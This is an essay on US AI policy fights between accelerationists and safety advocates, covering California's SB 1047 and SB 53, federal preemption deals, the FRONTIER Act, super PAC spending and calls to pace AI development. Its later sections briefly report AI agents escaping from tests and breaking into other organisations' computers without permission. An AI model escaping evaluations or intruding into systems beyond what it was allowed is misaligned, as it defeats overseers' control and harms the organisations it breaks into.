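D/acc had links to prominent accelerationists before Buterin published his first essay on it. The essay's acknowledgements, which BlockBeats reprinted with a Chinese translation, thank Sriram Krishnan for comments, along with Nate Soares of MIRI and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Krishnan was then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Commenting on a draft doesn't mean agreeing with it, however. Soares later co-wrote a book calling for a worldwide ban, and Krishnan joined an administration that rejected almost all the restrictions Soares wanted.

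Andreessen shared Buterin's finished essay approvingly, and his firm has since published at least two long conversations with Buterin. Andreessen was friendlier to him than to most people who worry about extinction, but this didn't require Andreessen to change how he invests. Verdon also discussed d/acc at length with Buterin, who invented it, but as a representative of e/acc.

The best examples of joint spending involve Peter Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, which belongs more to the tech right than to e/acc. In 2024 it led a $45 million investment in Polymarket, a prediction market. Buterin, who considers such markets a form of information defence, also invested. In 2025 Founders Fund and OpenAI's startup fund were among the investors who put $30 million into Valthos, which builds software to detect and respond to biological threats. A supporter of d/acc would be pleased with both investments,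 but the hope of making money could explain each of them, and neither required Founders Fund to believe anything about superintelligence.

Adopting d/acc would cost these investors money only if they favoured a defensive technology over a more profitable one because it was defensive. For example, they might turn down a promising company whose product mainly helped attackers, or pay for air filters in schools with no prospect of a return. None of the best-known figures in e/acc has publicly made a choice like that in d/acc's name. So far, their agreement with Buterin has led them to listen to him, which they don't do for Yudkowsky, and to host him on their podcasts.

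## State laws, campaign money and the calls to slow down

Laws are a harder test of agreement than an investor having Buterin on a podcast, because companies have to obey them. Since 2024 the two camps have fought over who should write the rules for the most powerful AI models, and by 2026 both were funding election campaigns against each other.

### Two California bills

The first large fight was over SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as an attack that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. Developers would also have had to hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut their models down, and the state's attorney general could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe.

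Andreessen's firm, Meta, Google and OpenAI campaigned against the bill. Anthropic asked for changes. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, made several of them, and Amodei then wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk supported the bill even though it could have covered xAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were.

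Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. By then safety advocates had given up the strongest parts of the earlier bill, including the duty to take reasonable care. SB 53 instead makes a company follow the safety plan it publishes, so a company can comply by following a weak plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, objects in *The path for federal frontier AI governance* that no American law or proposal requires a company's precautions to be good enough for the danger.

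Accelerationists changed their positions less than safety advocates did. Dean Ball praised SB 53's drafters for their restraint. Andreessen's firm found some of the new bill thoughtful but still objected to a state regulating how companies develop AI. Safety advocates had accepted a much weaker law that left out most of what they originally wanted. Even so, in October 2025, after Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of frightening people to capture the regulators.

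### The bargain

In *A Coalition For The Future*, Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, describes a "grand bargain" that guests were discussing in back rooms at The Curve in October 2025. Safety advocates would get federal rules for the most capable models, and accelerationists would get preemption, meaning that federal law would override the state laws they detest. Leicht met few people there who would have turned the deal down.

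Accelerationists stood to gain much more from preemption than relief from SB 53. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state bills about AI in 2025, of which states enacted 131, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Few of those laws concern catastrophes, since only California, New York and Illinois have passed laws about frontier models, the most capable AI models. The trade group also claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends on his guess about adoption.

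In return, accelerationists would have to accept federal supervision of the leading companies, and could no longer dismiss supervision as something only California wants. Safety advocates would gain rules that applied in every state, enforced by a government that knows more about weapons and foreign spies than California does. But they would lose the states as a backup, which is a serious loss given that SB 53 exists only because Congress had done nothing.

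Leicht found deep distrust, partly because many of the guests had fought each other over SB 1047. The timing of the deal gave safety advocates reason to worry. Preemption could begin on the day the president signed the law, but the safety rules would depend on Trump's officials to hire testers and punish violations, and they might do neither. Accelerationists had reason to fear that safety advocates would treat the federal rules as a first step and later push for a pause. Within weeks of the conference, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Leicht thought the statement confirmed many observers' fears about the safety movement, while angry posts about Anthropic and SB 53 made others doubt that accelerationists would compromise.

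In *Be It Enacted*, Ball drafted a law that would answer the safety side's main worry. It pairs federal transparency duties for frontier companies with limits on state AI rules. The limits would expire after three years, while the duties would last indefinitely. If Trump's officials enforced nothing, the states could regulate AI again in the fourth year. The design gives accelerationists less security, since they would have to get Congress to renew the limits every three years.

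### Seven versions of the trade

Politicians have tried the trade in several forms, some of which left out one half of it.

| Date | Proposal | State AI laws | Federal safety rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Moratorium in a budget bill | Frozen for ten years | None | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| December 2025 | Trump's executive order | Lawsuits, and loss of some broadband grants | None | Colorado rewrote its AI law |
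| March 2026 | White House framework | One national standard | "Minimally burdensome" | No law |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act (draft) | No rules on developing models for three years | Safety plans, audits, incident reports | Led to the FRONTIER Act |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | No new duties on risk transparency, audits or incident reports | Audits, incident reports, emergency power to suspend a model | Awaiting a rewrite |
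| September 2026 | Senate talks | Overridden | Duty of care, power to block a release | Stalled |
| November 2026 | Trahan's outline | Only the weaker ones give way | Wider incident reports, audits of AI that improves itself | No full text yet |

The 99 to 1 vote overstates the Senate's opposition to preemption, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's chief champion, voted to remove it once he knew he had lost. The Institute for Law & AI reasonably concluded from the defeat that the next moratorium would have to come with some real federal policy, since Republicans needed seven Democratic votes in the Senate to pass one outside the budget process.

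Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill. Leicht's *The Night Before Preemption* describes $10 million behind the attempt and a coalition against it that stretched from Steve Bannon to Joseph Gordon-Levitt. When that attempt failed too, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It created a task force in the Justice Department whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme.

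An executive order can't repeal a state law, as the privacy campaigner Alan Butler has argued at each stage, but states can still give in to pressure. Colorado replaced its AI act with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia proposed a bill much like SB 53, with published safety plans and whistleblower protections. The White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The administration was attacking the laws safety advocates cared about most before offering the advocates anything in exchange.

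Its first offer came on 20 March 2026, in a framework for legislation. *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, a response on LessWrong, welcomed the idea that Congress should pass laws instead of only forbidding states to, and praised the framework's protections for free speech. But it rejected the proposal because the framework would override state laws where they mattered most and replace them with "essentially nothing".

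### The draft that came closest

In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which was much closer to Leicht's bargain. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that the bill would have made developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish how they deal with catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable dangers of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could have cost $1 million a day. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also lists whistleblower protections and independent organisations to verify safety among the bill's provisions. For three years, the bill would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models, but not how people used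 them.

Safety groups rejected the trade at once. Brad Carson, the former congressman who attended Faggella's symposium, is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation. He called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing minimum standard into a maximum. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but said it didn't justify stopping states from acting. Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the three-year freeze.

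People disagreed about how much power the draft would take from the states. The Institute for Law & AI judged it the best federal attempt so far but thought Congress should pass it only with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers. One analyst called the preemption "sweeping", and *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* replied that it was "extremely narrow". Such a disagreement could arise if, for example, a state made companies pay for an independent audit before releasing a model. A company might say that this regulates development, because engineers would have to change the model to pass the audit, while the state might answer that it regulates only the release.

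Meanwhile, the administration was improvising its own rules. In June, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, it effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's most powerful models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. The group calls this a de facto licensing scheme. Accelerationists who had opposed legislation because it might lead to licensing now faced something like licensing, with no published criteria or clear right of appeal because no legislation had established it.

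### The FRONTIER Act and the Senate

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would apply to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and let the commerce secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Obernolte's sponsorship was a change from 2025, when his fellow Republicans asked for preemption and offered no safety rules in return.

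The bill also preempts less. Section 9(b) would bar states from adding their own duties on openness about risks, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect children from chatbots, decide what software to buy and regulate the businesses that use AI. Leicht had wanted to exchange narrow federal rules for broad preemption, but in this bill both are narrow. The largest developers would benefit because they would no longer face a different audit in each state. Startups that never train such large models would gain less, although accelerationists usually say they are protecting startups.

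Senators were discussing a stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that negotiators wanted developers to have a duty of care, which SB 53 had dropped. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and a company could challenge its decision in federal court. In exchange, the bill would override state AI laws. Cruz, the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating it, but they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reports that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, also raised concerns publicly.

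By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said he was frustrated and that his committee could not act before the election (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A week later Cantwell published her own framework, with federal standards, continuous testing and an emergency line to China (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*).

### A floor or a ceiling

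The midterm elections of 3 November changed the bargaining. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would rewrite Section 9(b) as "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only state laws that protect people less than it does.

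California gives developers 15 days to report most serious safety incidents, while New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. If Congress also chose 15 days, a federal law that set a ceiling on state requirements would override New York's shorter deadline. A law that set only a floor would leave that deadline in place, and a company operating in every state would have to meet it.

A floor therefore gives accelerationists almost nothing. It removes only state laws weaker than the federal one, and a company that obeys the federal law would usually satisfy those anyway. Trahan's outline keeps the safety half of Leicht's bargain and drops most of the other half. Unsurprisingly, Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

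Other Democrats want the same thing. Ted Lieu, who will join the House leadership in January, accepts that federal rules may displace state ones but would reject a ceiling on how strict state rules can be, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). He and a Texas Republican have proposed a law that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the most powerful AI systems to be shut down.

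Democrats can't impose a floor alone, because they need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster and so would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and, if every member voted, 290 representatives, which means 11 Republicans in the Senate and as many as 31 in the House. Republicans were in a weaker position in 2025, when they needed seven Democrats to get preemption. A compromise is still more likely to get the votes, although safety advocates can now ask for more in return.

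There are some signs of agreement. Cruz hopes the two parties can find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group, said he wanted one consistent national approach, not preemption "for its own sake". *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia told the same audience, "Three years is a lifetime in AI". He plans to reintroduce his Utah bill.

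### What each side paid to beat the other

While legislators negotiated, donors from the two camps funded opposing political groups in an election. Leading the Future, the super PAC founded by Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman, supports light federal regulation that would override state laws. Public First, which Anthropic helps to fund, supports stricter safeguards. Each group has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

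| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and Public First supplied its own total. A tracker run by Molly White puts spending by all AI super PACs lower, at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The larger figures presumably include other kinds of spending.

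The number of winners is a poor measure of influence. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without its support, whereas Public First backed fewer candidates and spent more than three times as much per candidate. Public First's winners include Wiener, who will take his ideas from SB 1047 and SB 53 to Congress.

Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, ran in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. The two networks spent about $23 million on the race between them. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so his defeat did not give Leading the Future an ally against regulation. The group may have hoped to scare other legislators out of writing similar laws.

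If this was a victory, it also mobilised safety advocates, and so many OpenAI employees complained that Brockman withdrew a planned gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor Leading the Future had named, announced in October that he wouldn't give again. That month Sam Altman said AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

The general election went no better for the industry. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported in late October that the industry's super PACs were changing tactics because voters in both parties disliked them. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, and he then endorsed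 state AI regulation.

But if Leading the Future's aim is to stop a law, it needs far less support than it would to pass one, as NDTV Profit points out. The group ended the campaign with just over $20 million, and its spokesman reminded reformers that they need 60 votes in the Senate.

Leicht had asked both camps to think twice before using their super PACs against people nearly as hopeful about technology as themselves, but they did it anyway. Public First's $63 million is slightly more than Good Ventures promised the Abundance and Growth Fund over three years. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts their political giving over the whole cycle at $116 million. Neither has publicly spent anything close to that on a project the two camps share.

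### The calls to slow down

The election followed a summer in which AI agents repeatedly escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' computers. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" asked for a slower pace of AI development, and on 12 September Amodei argued for one in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed three steps: AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the companies would then coordinate how fast they developed AI, and governments would cooperate across borders.

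Anthropic committed itself to the first step, letting evaluators in, without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing, but he promised only that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Musk posted "Dario is right" without committing to anything. The agreement was unusual because the three men run competing companies and Musk had spent years attacking the other two. It was strongest on the step that required the least sacrifice. Letting evaluators in may embarrass a company and slow some of its work, but the company can do it without falling far behind. Coordinating the pace means giving up months of progress and trusting rivals to do the same.

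Sacks, who had told worried companies to slow down by themselves, objected mostly to involving the government. His advice would be enough if each company's risks fell only on its own customers, but a company that slows down alone still faces whatever its rivals build. Companies that slow down together may run into American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. They might need at least a promise from the government not to prosecute them. An accelerationist who prefers voluntary restraint to regulation could support such a promise without accepting anything else in Amodei's essay.

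Andreessen's firm has publicised Eddy Lazzarin's case against a pause. Rogue agents do little to weaken Andreessen's own argument about deaths that AI could have prevented. Someone persuaded by that argument can see the agents as a serious engineering problem and still want companies to fix it without pausing.

The government responded with an agreement that did not limit the pace of AI development. On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

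The accord is still the broadest proposal that people from both camps have signed. In 2025, *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* agreed on a list that included external auditors. Accelerationists had warned that auditors would be the beginning of state control, but Trump and xAI have now endorsed the idea. An auditor matters most when a company wants to release something the auditor thinks is dangerous, but under the accord a company can ignore its auditor without breaking the law. The FRONTIER Act would make outside audits compulsory, so companies that mean what they signed should find that part of the bill easy to support.

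### The other coalition

Instead of bargaining with accelerationists, safety advocates could join the much larger number of people who dislike AI for other reasons, many of whom have no interest in abundance and regard it as a slogan for billionaires. NDTV Profit reports that on election day two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

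Parts of this coalition already exist. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047. Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, all signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence. Union members worry about wages, and religious conservatives worry about children, families and machines that imitate people. They can join the coalition for these reasons without believing that AI could kill everyone.

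In Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Its criteria for superintelligence include speeding up AI research and entering secure computer systems without permission. AI agents have already entered such systems without permission, so the ban might cover models that companies already have, depending on how many criteria a system must meet. Accelerationists are right to see a bill like this as a much bigger threat than SB 53.

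Leicht thinks the coalition is a mistake for safety advocates too. In September 2025, Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* warned that they were summoning spirits they could not control. Leicht's *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* gives the practical reason. Allies who agree that AI needs rules will want different ones once drafting starts. A union that fears for its members' jobs could ask for a law on AI and frontier risks, but a law about jobs would suit it better. Politicians can then satisfy an angry public with rules that are easy to write and easy to dodge, and do nothing about the most dangerous models.

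A town that votes down a data centre, for example, protects its water and electricity bills, but the developer may build in the next county, and the model it trains there will be just as dangerous. A safety advocate who wants to slow AI down might hope that enough refusals would make computing scarce, but one of the safety camp's main funders is paying to get energy projects approved faster.

Anger can also turn violent. *AI populism's warning shots* describes two attacks on Altman's home within four days, one with a Molotov cocktail and one with a gun. In Indiana, somebody fired 13 shots at the home of a councilman who had approved a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. Most AI safety thinkers condemned the attacks on Altman, but reactions on Instagram were different. These events suggest that safety advocates would have little control over other members of a mass movement.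 They don't show that safety advocates caused the violence, and the Indiana note concerned a local building project.

The case for a broader movement starts from the public's existing anger. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that safety advocates worked behind the scenes for years because they feared that publicity would start a race. The race started anyway, and their silence left room for lobbyists, populist politicians and radicals. *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?*, a post on an effective altruist forum, similarly argues that populism will grow whether or not safety advocates take part.

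Others reply to Leicht that hardly anyone has tried to build a coalition. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that almost no major safety organisation had worked on building one, and that just over a thousand people had promised to join a march on Washington. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little that unites striking Hollywood writers, neighbours of a data centre and researchers who write about the singularity. That could mean a coalition is impossible, or that nobody has yet done the work of building one.

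Events since late 2025 count partly against Leicht's advice. He urged both camps to make a deal then, while they still could, because AI politics was about to get uglier. It did, but that helped elect a Congress in which safety advocates can demand a floor on regulation instead of accepting a ceiling. They also probably did not pass up a good offer. The White House's March 2026 framework contained almost nothing on catastrophic risk, and the draft that addressed it arrived in June, after months of public pressure.

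On the other hand, a federal floor would protect nobody if Trump vetoed it. If Congress had passed something like Ball's draft at the end of 2025, federal transparency rules would have been in force before the summer's attacks. Anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years should see losing a year as a major sacrifice for better terms.

Leicht's point about diverging demands also holds up. Voters who care about data centres have given safety advocates leverage, but they haven't asked them to use it to get audits of frontier models. The two groups also want different futures. If researchers solved alignment tomorrow, most safety advocates would want people to have the cures and wealth that AI could bring, but many people who voted against data centres would still vote against data centres.
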